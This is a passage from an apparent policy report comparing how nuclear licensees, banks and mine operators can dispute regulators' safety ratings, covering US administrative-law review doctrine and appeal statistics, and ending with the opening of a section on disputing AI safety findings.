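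Few disputes can take this route, because most ratings never lead to an order. Under its enforcement policy, the NRC also doesn't normally fine a licensee for a violation it has rated by colour. It keeps fines mainly for cases with actual harm, deliberate wrongdoing or interference with its oversight. In 2005 it proposed a $5.45 million fine over severe corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant, which had also received a Red rating. But the fine was for the violations, and a challenge to it could have been resolved without deciding whether the Red rating was correct.

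Recent Supreme Court rulings could change how licensees contest fines. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) violated the Seventh Amendment by imposing fines for securities fraud through in-house hearings. The amendment guarantees a jury in many lawsuits over money. The Court reasoned that it applied because the fines were meant to punish, which is traditionally the work of courts, and because the charge closely resembled common-law fraud.

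The Court limited the effect of that ruling on 4 June 2026. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had fined four phone companies a total of about $196 million over their handling of customers' location data. According to A&O Shearman's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Power To Fine Regulated Parties Without Jury Trial* (2026), the FCC first proposes a fine, considers the company's written reply, and then issues an order. The company can pay and appeal, or do nothing. If it does nothing, the government has to sue and prove its case from the beginning, before a jury if the company wants one.

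The Court upheld this process by eight votes to one, because the company owes nothing until the government wins at trial. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) notes that companies may now be more willing to refuse payment and wait for a trial. It adds that, according to a brief filed in the case, at least eleven other federal laws have similar arrangements.

The NRC falls between the two agencies. Like the FCC, it must rely on the Justice Department to sue for an unpaid fine. But unlike the Communications Act, the Atomic Energy Act doesn't guarantee the licensee a completely new trial. The NRC could also argue that no jury is needed, because nuclear safety rules have no close equivalent in the common law. The Supreme Court has allowed agencies to impose fines in-house on that basis, and *Jarkesy* did not overturn those cases.

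If a licensee did get a new trial, it could show a jury its evidence about when a pump failed, which no rating dispute allows. But the jury would decide whether the licensee broke a requirement and owed the money, and the NRC would not have to change the finding's colour even if the licensee won.

Neither ruling gives the licensee a right to a jury over a White with no fine attached. The FCC case may still help the licensee on finality. The Court treated the FCC's orders as non-binding partly because the agency can't hold an unpaid fine against a company in other proceedings until a court has ordered payment. The NRC has no such restriction and counts a White against the plant as soon as the rating is final. A licensee could argue that this is the kind of legal consequence the FCC's orders lack, but no court has yet had to consider the argument.

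## How courts review an agency's technical judgment

If a court agreed to hear a licensee's case against a rating, it would normally apply arbitrary-and-capricious review, the APA's test for discretionary agency decisions. The judges would ask whether the NRC considered the right factors and explained its choice sensibly, not whether they would have made the same choice, and they would not re-rate the finding themselves. Cases about cars, chemicals and nuclear waste give a fairly clear idea of how a court would apply this test to an NRC colour rating.

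### State Farm: four ways for a decision to fail

The standard account of the test comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co.* (1983), usually called *State Farm*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had required new cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts. In 1981, after a change of president, it cancelled the requirement before it took effect. It reasoned that nearly all manufacturers would fit detachable automatic belts, that many people would detach them, and that the requirement might therefore save few lives.

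According to Pierce (2026), the Court ruled against the agency because it had failed to consider an alternative to cancelling the requirement and had relied on a factual finding that didn't match the evidence in the record. The obvious alternative was to require airbags, which nobody has to buckle. The agency had also overlooked that an automatic belt keeps protecting someone who does nothing, while an ordinary belt protects only people who fasten it every time.

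All nine justices agreed about the airbags, but four thought the agency had adequately explained its decision on the belts. Justice Rehnquist wrote for the four that a new administration could reasonably reassess the costs and benefits of an old rule.

*State Farm* lists four faults, any one of which is enough to make a decision arbitrary. The rating examples here are invented.

| The agency | What that could look like in a rating |
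|---|---|
| relied on factors Congress did not want it to consider | Staff chose White because the licensee had criticised the NRC in public |
| ignored an important part of the problem | Staff never considered a backup pump that the licensee had described |
| gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence | Staff assumed the pump was out for 30 days, although a log shows it running 10 days before the discovery |
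| reached a conclusion too implausible to be a difference of opinion or the result of expertise | Staff assumed that one broken pump would disable another at a different plant |

### Checking the reasons instead of the answer

Suppose staff rated the invented pump finding White by assuming a 55% recovery rate, and a judge thought the licensee's figure of 65% was more likely to be right. The White rating would still stand if staff had considered the licensee's evidence and given a plausible reason for choosing 55%, such as that the operators had rarely practised the task.

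The NRC's own appeal panel must let a modelling assumption stand once staff have documented why they kept it, but a judge would also ask whether the evidence supports their reason. If staff wrote that operators had never practised restarting the pump, but training records in the file showed that they practised every year, the licensee would have a good argument in court and probably none in an internal appeal.

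Agencies lose these cases fairly often. A Harvard Law Review comment, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), cites research by Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein on court challenges to the EPA and the National Labor Relations Board. Courts upheld the agencies about 64% of the time, and the rate was essentially the same whether judges were reviewing for arbitrariness or interpreting a statute. This suggests that judges don't simply approve whatever an agency decides. The figure isn't an estimate of the NRC's chances, though, because the research dates from 2008, neither agency rates nuclear plants, and people tend to sue when they think they can win.

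### The record rule

Judges review a decision on the administrative record, meaning the material the agency had when it decided. They don't normally hold a trial, and neither side can call new experts. In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), a case about a refusal to let a new bank open, the Supreme Court told lower courts to use the existing record, not create a new one. Exceptions are rare, but judges may make one when, for example, someone has strong evidence that officials acted in bad faith.

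The regulatory conference is therefore more important than it may seem, because a licensee that might sue has to give the NRC its evidence first. If staff had rejected Dominion's heat calculation for V.C. Summer, the calculation would still have been in the record, and a judge could have asked whether the staff's reasons made sense. A judge would probably have refused to consider the calculation, however good it was, if Dominion had finished it a month after the final letter.

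Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), a court can uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave at the time, so NRC lawyers couldn't defend a poorly reasoned final letter with new reasons in court. The NRC changed its account of what TVA had done wrong at Browns Ferry, and in court it would probably have had to defend the Red rating on the last account it gave.

The licensee doesn't see the SERP's worksheet. If the NRC included it in the record, the licensee would learn which assumptions staff were unsure about. But agencies often leave internal deliberations out of the record, and the NRC could defend the rating without the worksheet. The licensee might then have to argue about what belongs in the record before it could argue about the rating.

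### Baltimore Gas: predictions nobody can check yet

Judges are most reluctant to interfere when an agency makes a scientific prediction in its own field. The leading case, the Supreme Court's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), is about the NRC.

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. To avoid arguing about nuclear waste in every reactor case, the NRC required its licensing boards to use a single table of figures for the environmental effects of making reactor fuel and disposing of it. The disputed figure was a zero. The boards had to assume that long-lived waste would not leak once sealed in a permanent underground store, although no such store existed.

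The NRC knew that this was uncertain. According to McChesney (1983), in *Vermont Yankee Revisited*, Judge Bazelon of the D.C. Circuit had faulted the agency for failing to allow for consideration of the uncertainties. The Supreme Court reversed the D.C. Circuit by eight votes to none, the second time it had done so over this rule. Justice O'Connor gave three main reasons:

- The table had a limited purpose. The NRC had considered the uncertainty about long-term storage for the industry as a whole and concluded that it was too small to affect the decision to license any one reactor.
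- The zero was one figure among many, and the NRC had deliberately used high estimates elsewhere in the table to compensate.
- The NRC was making a prediction within its expertise, at the frontiers of science, where a court should generally be at its "most deferential".

The Court accepted the NRC's assumption that the waste would never leak, without deciding whether it was true, because the NRC had admitted the uncertainty, explained why it thought the uncertainty didn't matter for a single licence, and allowed for it. The Court issued *State Farm* 18 days later. The car safety agency in that case had ignored the option of requiring airbags, whereas the NRC had discussed the main objection to its figure.

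In a rating dispute, this deference would apply most clearly to estimates such as the yearly probability of a rare flood. It would apply less to the date a pump failed, because O'Connor contrasted scientific predictions with simple findings of fact, and judges can check that date in a maintenance log. O'Connor's first reason wouldn't help the NRC much, because a licensee could point out that a colour rating, unlike a figure in a generic table, has an immediate effect on one plant. The second would help only if staff could show that their other assumptions had favoured the licensee.

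### Seven County: deference on what counts as significant

The Supreme Court restated this deference more broadly in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, had approved an 88-mile line to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. Its environmental report was more than 3,600 pages long but did not fully analyse the extra oil drilling and refining that the line might lead to. The D.C. Circuit cancelled the approval, partly for that reason.

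The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, said that under arbitrary-and-capricious review a court asks only whether the agency's action was "reasonable and reasonably explained". He added that courts must be at their most deferential when an agency makes speculative, predictive or scientific judgments, or "decides what qualifies as significant or feasible or the like". Courts therefore had to uphold the Board's choices about what to study as long as they fell within "a broad zone of reasonableness".

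The NRC would quote the line about what qualifies as significant. In a dispute like Columbia's, it could argue that deciding whether a potential was "substantial" is the kind of judgment Kavanaugh meant.

The licensee could reply that the case was about NEPA, which only requires agencies to study environmental effects and doesn't tell them what to decide. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) says the ruling may clarify the old standards, modify them or create something entirely new, so its reach is uncertain. The licensee could also cite a footnote in the opinion, where Kavanaugh wrote that a company whose project an agency turns down can still bring an ordinary challenge, for instance by arguing that the agency gave environmental effects too much weight. A licensee with a White finding is closer to that company than to the railway's opponents, because the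 agency has acted against it.

The other three participating justices agreed with the result but not the broad language. Justice Sotomayor would have decided the case on the narrower ground that the Board had no legal authority to reject the railway over drilling or refining elsewhere.

### What Loper Bright changed

Until 2024, courts also deferred to agencies on many questions of law. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a judge who found a statute ambiguous had to accept the agency's reading if it was permissible. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), where the lower courts had accepted a regulator's view that a fisheries statute let it make herring boats pay for government-approved observers. The Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, although they can still treat an agency's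 view as useful evidence.

The Court left deference on other questions in place. It noted that the APA requires deferential review of agencies' policy choices and findings of fact. Congress can also give an agency the power to define a word, in which case the judge checks that the agency stayed within that power and reasoned properly. One of the Court's examples is a law that requires companies to tell the NRC about defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as defined in the NRC's regulations. Congress has not given the NRC similar power to define "White", because the colours don't appear in any statute.

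A single rating dispute can raise several kinds of questions, and judges would treat each kind differently. Suppose the pump in the hypothetical case supplies cooling water from a building that another company owns.

| Question | Type | How a judge would approach it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Atomic Energy Act let the NRC set rules for a pump in that building? | Meaning of a statute | Decide it independently, under *Loper Bright* |
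| Did an NRC regulation require the licensee to test the pump every month? | Meaning of a regulation | Accept the NRC's reading only if the regulation is truly ambiguous and the reading is reasonable and considered, under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) |
| Was the pump out for 30 days or 10? | Fact | Accept the NRC's finding if the record supports it |
| How often would operators have restarted it in time? | Prediction | Accept a reasoned estimate, with the most deference |
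| Should an increase of 2.5 in a million count as White? | Policy | Accept the NRC's thresholds if it explained them and applied them properly |

*Loper Bright* changes only how courts answer statutory questions. Most licensees don't raise these, because they accept that the NRC can regulate their equipment but dispute what happened to it. TVA came closer to a legal argument at Browns Ferry when it complained about the testing code. The NRC enforces that code through its regulations, so *Kisor* would have been more relevant than *Loper Bright*.

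Lawyers still disagree about which questions are legal and which are technical. Bolinder (2026), in *Dodging Chevron's Redux*, argues that before arbitrary-and-capricious review, a court must find the statute that authorises the agency's action, work out how far that authority goes, and decide whether the agency stayed within it. The worry is that judges could bring back something like *Chevron* by treating a legal question as a technical one.

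The Harvard comment criticises how *Seven County* divided questions of law from questions of fact. NEPA requires a "detailed" environmental report, and the Court agreed that the meaning of "detailed" is a question of law. It then treated the amount of detail a particular report needs as mostly a question of fact, and deferred to the Board. Whether a question counts as legal or factual has mattered much more since *Loper Bright*, because an agency now gets no binding deference on the law and a great deal on its technical judgment. An agency defending a rating will therefore call as much of the dispute technical as it can.

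### Chemical Manufacturers: a model that did not fit

Courts' deference to an agency's technical judgment does not extend to a model that has no sensible connection to what it is modelling. The D.C. Circuit ruled against the EPA for this reason in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994).

The EPA had put methylene diphenyl diisocyanate (MDI), a chemical used to make polyurethane foam, on a list of "high-risk" air pollutants. Factories that cut their emissions early could get more time to meet new limits, but the EPA restricted how far they could qualify by cutting other pollutants instead of those on the list.

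To estimate how much MDI people might breathe in, the EPA used a general model of how gases spread through the air. But MDI is a solid at ordinary temperatures, and the manufacturers argued that it wouldn't spread as the model predicted. The court agreed because the EPA had not shown a rational relationship between the model and the known behaviour of the chemical.

The court said that judges will look more closely when an agency applies a model rigidly and a company brings specific evidence that the model doesn't fit its case. It did not require the EPA to justify a general model again for every chemical, which would have made the model almost useless.

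*Chemical Manufacturers* is probably the most useful precedent for a licensee disputing a risk estimate. The licensee could identify a feature of the plant that the model leaves out and show how much it changes the result, as Dominion did with portable equipment at V.C. Summer. If NRC staff had kept the Yellow rating and answered only that the model gave no credit for the equipment, Dominion could have cited the case. Complaining that PRA is uncertain would achieve nothing, since the NRC admits that.

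### The Benzene case: when a risk has to be significant

A court can also find that an agency skipped a step the law requires. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the workplace limit for benzene from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia, but most of the evidence came from much higher exposures. Its policy was to assume that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe unless someone proves otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage.

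The Supreme Court rejected the new limit, five to four. Justice Stevens, joined on this point by three other justices, read the workplace safety statute as requiring OSHA to show first that workers faced a significant risk under the existing limit and that the new one would reduce it. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is plainly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling petrol vapour significant.

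Stevens gave the agency wide discretion between those two figures. He wrote that OSHA didn't need an exact probability or anything close to scientific certainty, and that it could use cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientific opinion supported them. But it had to estimate the risk well enough to explain why it was significant.

A licensee couldn't use the Benzene case to make the NRC quantify the risk of every finding, because the decision interpreted OSHA's statute and Congress hasn't required the NRC to find a significant risk before it inspects a plant more closely. The NRC's own procedure is a better basis for the argument. When the procedure sets a risk threshold, staff who rate a finding White have to explain why the increase in risk was large enough to meet it. They don't have to give a probability when the procedure uses a flowchart, but they do have to explain the answers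 they chose.

### Documented, unexplained and inconsistent ratings

Under these cases, a well-documented rating is difficult to overturn. A court would probably have upheld Columbia's White rating, because staff answered the licensee's claims one by one. A judge might have found "substantial potential" a vague standard and still upheld the rating.

An agency is much more likely to lose in court if it fails to answer an objection, even on a very technical subject. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court temporarily blocked an EPA plan to reduce ozone-forming pollution from 23 states. Commenters had asked whether the EPA's cost calculations would still hold if some states dropped out, and about half later did. Five justices thought the EPA had probably not given a reasoned answer, though they did not rule that its calculations were wrong. A licensee therefore benefits from making each objection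 specific and putting it in writing before the final letter, so that any failure to answer it appears in the record.

Inconsistency is a weaker ground for a challenge than it sounds, because an agency can change its position if it acknowledges the change, gives good reasons, and considers people who had relied on the old one. The Supreme Court confirmed this rule in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). Companies that made flavoured vaping liquids complained that the Food and Drug Administration had told them to submit one kind of evidence and then rejected their applications for lacking another. The Court unanimously found the rejections consistent enough with the agency's earlier guidance.

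A licensee would therefore need two findings that were alike in every important way but that staff gave different colours without explaining why. Staff can make such comparisons harder by limiting what they accept, as they did with Dominion's heat calculation.

Even a mistake by the agency may not be enough to overturn a rating, because judges must ignore errors that did not harm the challenger's case under the APA. If staff should have put the hypothetical pump's outage at 20 days instead of 30, the finding would still be White, so a judge would probably uphold the rating.

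If the error did matter, the court would normally send the case back to the agency, which could reach the same result or a different one. After *State Farm*, the government brought back a requirement for airbags or automatic belts in 1984. After the Benzene case, OSHA estimated the leukaemia risk and adopted the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987. A licensee that won in court could likewise receive a second White rating, with a better explanation.

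## Appeals of judgment-based ratings in banking and mining

Bank examiners and mine inspectors also grade safety, by applying written criteria and their own judgment, much as NRC staff do when they use a flowchart. They have no risk model that gives them a probability to compare with a threshold. Banks seldom appeal their grades, and when they do, someone inside the same regulator hears the appeal. Mine operators have contested theirs in huge numbers, before judges who don't work for the inspectors' agency.

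### CAMELS ratings and what a bad one costs

Federal regulators examine most US banks on site about once a year. Examiners score six components, known by their initials as CAMELS, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst): capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank can pay out cash when it has to) and sensitivity to market risk (how badly a change in interest rates or prices would hurt it). They also give the bank a composite rating, which is not an average of the six scores and can include any factor that bears significantly on the bank's condition. Two examiners could therefore agree on all six scores and still disagree about the composite.

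The most detailed account of how banks dispute these ratings is *When Bank Examiners Get It Wrong*, by law professor Julie Andersen Hill (2015). She explains that regulators commonly take formal enforcement action against banks rated 3 or worse. A bank with a poor rating also pays more for deposit insurance and may face limits on its growth, its brokered deposits and whom it can appoint as a senior executive. One newsletter she cites estimated that an enforcement order costs a $100 million community bank between $750,000 and $1 million.

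Unlike the NRC's colours, CAMELS ratings are confidential, and a bank can be penalised for disclosing its own. In 1999 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state banks, upheld a finding that a bank had broken the confidentiality rules by sending members of Congress copies of its appeal. Banks therefore have less reason than nuclear licensees to fight a rating to protect their reputation, but they also can't ask outsiders for support.

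### Appealing inside the regulator

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, appointed an ombudsman to hear appeals in 1993. State banks wanted the same, and in 1994 Congress required every federal bank regulator to set up an "independent" appeal process. The law's standard of independence is modest. The reviewer must not report, directly or indirectly, to the official who made the decision, as the FDIC notes in its new appeal guidelines. Regulators must also decide appeals quickly and protect banks from retaliation by examiners.

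Four regulators wrote four different sets of rules. This is how they stood when Hill studied them:

| Regulator | Who heard the appeal | How closely they reviewed it |
|---|---|---|
| OCC | A senior supervisor or the ombudsman, as the bank preferred | No clear written standard |
| Federal Reserve | A new panel for each appeal, then the president of the regional Reserve Bank, then a governor in Washington | Afresh in New York, but not in Minneapolis |
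| FDIC | The head of the division that did the examination, then a three-member committee | For consistency with FDIC policy and overall reasonableness, with the burden of proof on the bank |
| National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) | The regional office, then a committee, then the agency's board | No written standard |

The reviewer could matter as much as the rules. Samuel Golden, the OCC's first ombudsman, told Hill that he generally considered cases afresh and that he or his staff visited the bank about 95% of the time. He could also make a rating worse. His successor, Larry Hattix, said he deferred to neither side, but he visited only a minority of banks. A reviewer who doesn't visit the bank can check whether examiners applied the standard for classifying a loan, but will find it harder to judge whether they misread the bank's managers.

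Filing an appeal doesn't normally suspend the rating, although the OCC's ombudsman can grant a stay. The Federal Reserve gives banks 30 days to appeal, and the bank's board of directors has to approve the appeal.

### What Hill found

Hill read and classified the OCC's and FDIC's published appeal decisions, obtained other records through freedom-of-information requests, and interviewed four current or former officials. Her data end in 2012, and some start late because the agencies couldn't supply earlier records.

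| Regulator | Appeals | Institution won fully or partly | Regulator's decision upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCC ombudsman, 1994–2012 | 157 | 63 (40%) | 90 (57%) |
| Federal Reserve, 2001–2012 | 25 | 5 (20%) | 17 (68%) |
| FDIC, 2005–2012 | 58 | 5 (9%) | 35 (60%) |
| NCUA, 2002–2012 | 142 | 26 (18%) | 99 (70%) |

The remaining appeals ended in other ways, such as the bank withdrawing or the regulator deciding that the matter wasn't appealable. Hill concluded that banks seldom win, and at the OCC she counted only the 31 clear victories, or 20%. Another 32 decisions were mixed, and including them raises the figure to 40%. That is the better figure to compare with the other regulators, because a bank that gets its management score raised but keeps its composite rating has still won something.

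The highest appeal bodies rarely changed the agencies' decisions. The FDIC's committee decided 63 appeals from 1995 to 2012 and ruled fully for the bank in four. Hill's footnotes conflict on how many others had mixed outcomes. The NCUA's committee, which kept its records in a cardboard box passed from chair to chair, issued six decisions in the same period. The only credit union to win was disputing a $5,000 grant.

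Banks also rarely used the process. In 2012 the OCC's ombudsman decided nine appeals, when the agency supervised 1,783 banks, or about one for every 200. In a 2010 survey of credit unions, 21% said they had wanted to appeal but hadn't. Two-thirds of those feared retaliation from examiners, and nearly as many thought an appeal would make no difference. These answers are evidence against the view of the NCUA's executive director, who took the small number of appeals at his own agency as a sign that its examinations worked. Dissatisfied institutions may have been more likely to answer, as Hill acknowledges, so 21% could be too high. But it would have to be many times too high to be consistent with one appeal for every 200 banks.

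Banks appealed scores of 3 most often. In OCC cases where the published summary gave the score, banks had appealed 79 scores of 3, compared with 12 scores of 2, 32 of 4 and 17 of 5. Moving from a 3 to a 2 takes a bank out of the group that regulators commonly put under enforcement orders, just as moving from White to Green takes a nuclear plant out of extra inspection. Banks and nuclear licensees both seem to contest ratings most where a small change in the grade has the largest consequences.

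At the OCC, banks appealed the composite rating most often, in 37 cases, followed by the management rating in 32. They appealed the capital rating in 22 and the liquidity rating in 14. Hill thinks this is because the composite and management ratings are the most subjective. That is plausible, but banks would also appeal the composite most if they cared about it most. The high number for management is better evidence for her explanation, since management is only one of six components.

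Hill recommended three changes: direct access to a reviewer outside the examination staff, a fresh review of each case, and publication of every decision with the bank's identity removed.

### Builders Bank and the parts of a rating a court can review

Hill found no case in which a bank had taken the result of one of these appeals to court. In 2015, the year her study appeared, Builders Bank sued the FDIC over its rating without first appealing inside the agency. The FDIC had given the bank a composite rating of 4 after an examination that June, and the bank argued that it deserved a 3. The trial judge dismissed the suit because he thought the law left ratings entirely to the agency's discretion.

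The FDIC based its argument on capital, which is one of the six components of the rating. A federal statute lets the agency set whatever minimum level of capital it considers appropriate for a particular bank. Easterbrook (2017) wrote for an appeals court in *Builders Bank v. FDIC* that this didn't protect the whole rating from review by judges. The court assumed that judges can't question the amount of capital the FDIC demands, but said they can question what the agency does with that amount.

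In his example, the FDIC decides that a bank needs $5 million in net capital and finds that it has only $4 million. The bank can't argue in court that $3 million would be enough, but it can argue that examiners counted a $1 million asset as a liability and that it really has $6 million. A court could likewise ask whether the overall rating was arbitrary if examiners had scored the bank well on capital and badly on everything else.

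Easterbrook did not decide whether the law leaves any of the other five components to the agency, because neither side had argued the point. He also doubted that a CAMELS rating is a final decision, and courts normally dismiss challenges to decisions that aren't final. The FDIC had not raised that defence, nor had it objected that the bank skipped the agency's appeals committee. A regulator that raised both points might well win, so the decision helps a nuclear licensee less than it first appears to.

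No judge ruled on the rating itself. According to Justia's summary of the later appeal, *Builders Bank, LLC v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corp* (2019), the bank merged into another company and left banking, so its suit became moot. It then asked for damages, arguing that the rating had made its deposit insurance too expensive. The court refused because a bank that has overpaid has a separate legal route to a refund, which Builders hadn't used. A bank that stays in business could use that route to recover money it lost to a bad rating, which a nuclear licensee can't easily do.

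### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Bankers' main complaint about the FDIC was that its appeals committee wasn't independent. The committee's members were senior FDIC officials, many of whom worked on supervision. An article in the ABA Banking Journal (2025), the American Bankers Association's magazine, compared the committee to American football without separate replay officials.

The FDIC had already tried to fix this in January 2021, when it announced an Office of Supervisory Appeals staffed by outside reviewers with bank supervision experience who would serve fixed terms (ABA Banking Journal, 2021). After a change in leadership, the agency brought back the committee in 2022. It proposed the office again in July 2025 and approved it on 22 January 2026. *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill* (2026) says that the office's staff will come from outside the agency and will only decide appeals.

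The FDIC's Office of Supervisory Appeals opened on 4 August 2026 with three reviewing officials, according to Orrick's *FDIC announces Office of Supervisory Appeals is operational* (2026). Banks can now also appeal in connection with some enforcement actions, whereas the FDIC excluded formal enforcement decisions altogether when the law firm Alston & Bird (2025) compared the regulators' rules a year earlier. But the office is the final level of review, and it doesn't appear to give banks the direct access that Julie Hill recommended.

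Davis Wright Tremaine's *FDIC Finalizes (Again) Its Independent Office of Supervisory Appeals* (2026) notes that the OCC has also proposed changes to its own process. A weakness of the FDIC's reform is that a future board could abolish the office. The FDIC's board has already created it, abolished it and created it again.

Regulators have also proposed the first revision of CAMELS in thirty years. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Challenging Banking Agency Examination Results*, an article advising banks, says the new version would emphasise "material financial risk". It encourages banks to push back now because examiners may keep working in the old way for some time. If examiners come to rely more on a bank's finances and less on their opinion of its managers, evidence should settle more of these disputes, because a loan's repayment record is much easier to check than a board's competence.

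### The "significant and substantial" label in mining

The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), part of the US Department of Labor, inspects mines and issues a citation for each violation it finds. On the citation form, the inspector marks how likely an injury is, how serious it would be, how many people it would affect and how negligent the operator was. If the violation could contribute significantly and substantially to a hazard, the inspector also labels it "significant and substantial" (S&S).

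S&S labels matter most when a mine collects many of them. Under the Mine Act of 1977, MSHA can notify an operator that its mine has a "pattern" of S&S violations. After that, each new S&S violation an inspector finds within 90 days triggers an order withdrawing miners from the affected area until the operator fixes the problem. This can stop production at an underground coal mine.

A mine operator can contest the citation or the penalty before the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, which Congress made separate from the Labor Department. The Commission's judges hear sworn witnesses. The department has to prove that the significance rating is justified, although judges give weight to an experienced inspector's opinion. Either side can ask the commissioners to review a judge's decision, and then go to a federal appeals court.

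The judges use a test that the Commission set out in *Mathies Coal Company* (1984). The department must prove four things:

1. The operator violated a mandatory safety standard.
2. The violation contributed to a distinct safety hazard.
3. There is a reasonable likelihood that the hazard will result in an injury.
4. There is a reasonable likelihood that the injury will be reasonably serious.

Suppose an inspector finds a conveyor pulley without its guard. The missing guard violates a standard, and the hazard is that the pulley could catch someone's sleeve. The operator probably can't dispute that losing a hand is serious, so the argument will be about the third step. If miners walk past the pulley on every shift, the label should stand. If the pulley is behind a locked gate that workers open only when the belt is off, a judge may well remove the label. Neither side needs a risk model, because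 both can call witnesses who know how often the gate is open.

The likelihood language is still vague. The Commission has said that an injury can be reasonably likely without being more probable than not, but it has never given a percentage. The outcome can also depend on what the judge assumes. In *Knox Creek Coal Corporation v. Secretary of Labor* (2016), the violations concerned electrical enclosures meant to contain an explosion. A federal appeals court held that the third step assumes the hazard already exists, so the department only had to show that the hazard would probably injure someone, not that it was likely to arise.

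For example, if the hazard has a 10% chance of arising and a 90% chance of causing an injury once it has arisen, a risk model would use the overall 9% chance of injury. Under *Knox Creek*, the third step is about the 90%. Later in 2016 the Commission moved the likelihood of the hazard into the second step, so the 10% matters again, but a judge considers it separately and never multiplies the two.

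In *Buck Creek Coal v. MSHA* (1995), another appeals court rejected the argument that a mine's fire precautions meant a fire hazard was not significant. Energy Northwest made a similar argument about other protections at its Columbia nuclear plant. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) would credit such protections in proportion to how well they work.

### Settlements and the backlog after 2006

Most contests end in a settlement, which a Commission judge must approve. The department may agree to drop the label, reduce the penalty or both. Counting judges' rulings would therefore miss most of the labels that operators succeed in removing, and counting settlements would include labels that the department gave up to save time, so neither count would give a success rate comparable to Hill's. Outcomes are also skewed toward removal, because the Commission has held that a judge can't add an S&S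 label that the department didn't ask for.

Mine operators had more reason to contest violations after penalties rose in 2006 and 2007. Twelve miners died after an explosion at the Sago mine in West Virginia in January 2006, and Congress responded with a law that increased the largest penalties. MSHA raised its ordinary penalties the following year. Operators contested fewer than one in ten violations before the changes and roughly a quarter by 2009. Industry representatives also blamed the increase on MSHA's cutbacks to the informal conferences where operators had settled many disputes. By early 2010, about 16,000 cases were waiting at the Commission, several times the number before 2006.

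An operator that contested a citation still had to fix the violation on time, but the contest delayed the penalty and the S&S label's effect on the mine's record. Under MSHA's rules at the time, a violation counted towards a pattern only once it was final, so an operator with a bad record could stay out of the pattern process while its contests of S&S citations were pending, even if it expected to lose. In 2010 the Labor Department's inspector general reported that MSHA had never successfully used its pattern power in 32 years. The backlog explains only part of that, because most of those years came before it.

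The issue became urgent in April 2010, when an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia. Its operator had contested many citations, and the backlog of contested cases had helped the mine avoid a notice for a pattern of violations. A computer error had also kept MSHA from flagging the mine for a possible pattern.

Congress paid for more judges and lawyers to reduce the backlog, and in 2013 MSHA changed its rule so that it could count S&S violations as soon as inspectors issued them, without waiting for the Commission. This protects miners from delay, but a mine may now face withdrawal orders partly because of labels that a judge later removes. The NRC handles the same problem by waiting for the final rating and then backdating it. This keeps the record accurate, but by then the plant has gone months without extra inspection.

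### Comparing the two

| | Bank ratings | S&S labels |
|---|---|---|
| Number of disputes | Nine OCC ombudsman decisions in 2012 | Tens of thousands of contested violations a year around 2009 |
| Reviewer | Officials of the regulator | Judges of a separate commission |
| Share changed | 9% to 40%, depending on the regulator | No comparable figure, because most cases settle |
| Time to a decision | About 60 days at the OCC in 2013, against a goal of 45 | Often more than a year during the backlog |
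| Effect during the dispute | Rating normally stays in force | Hazard must be fixed, but until 2013 the label didn't count towards a pattern |

The mining cases show that people can dispute a judgment-based label in front of an outsider without a risk model, because *Mathies* divides the judgment into smaller questions, some of which witnesses can answer. For example, a judge can find out whether miners walk past a pulley. A CAMELS management score is harder to divide in this way because no comparable fact is central to whether a bank is well managed.

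Mine operators' contests rose sharply after 2006 because losing had become more expensive, and operators could also gain from delay. The Commission had existed since the 1970s, so the rise does not show that a separate commission causes more disputes. A bank gains nothing from delay, and its examiners will return within a year or so with wide discretion over its next rating. A bank also appeals a rating of the whole institution, whereas a mine operator contests one citation among many.

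The bank regulators are easier to compare because they all use nearly the same rating scale. Institutions won at least part of what they asked for in 40% of appeals to the OCC's ombudsman, who worked outside the examination staff, and in 9% at the FDIC, where the first appeal went to the head of the division responsible. This is the best evidence here that the reviewer's independence matters, but it isn't strong. The OCC's figures include the busy 1990s, while the FDIC's start in 2005. The two agencies also supervised different banks, and an ombudsman who visited almost every bank may have found more errors because he looked harder. As with the NRC, a higher success rate doesn't prove that the final ratings were more accurate.

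The FDIC's new office could provide a better test, since the same regulator will have used both kinds of reviewer. But the agency widened the right to appeal at the same time, and the rating system may change soon. If banks start to win more often, it will be hard to tell which change caused it.

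## Where developers can dispute AI safety findings today

As of December 2026, no regulator appears to grade AI safety findings the way the NRC grades faults at nuclear plants. The European Commission can decide that a developer has broken the law and fine it, and state attorneys general in the US can sue, but neither uses a scale of seriousness. The best-known levels are those that developers assign to their own models, such as the "Critical" cyber level that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra in September.

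### What the European Commission can do

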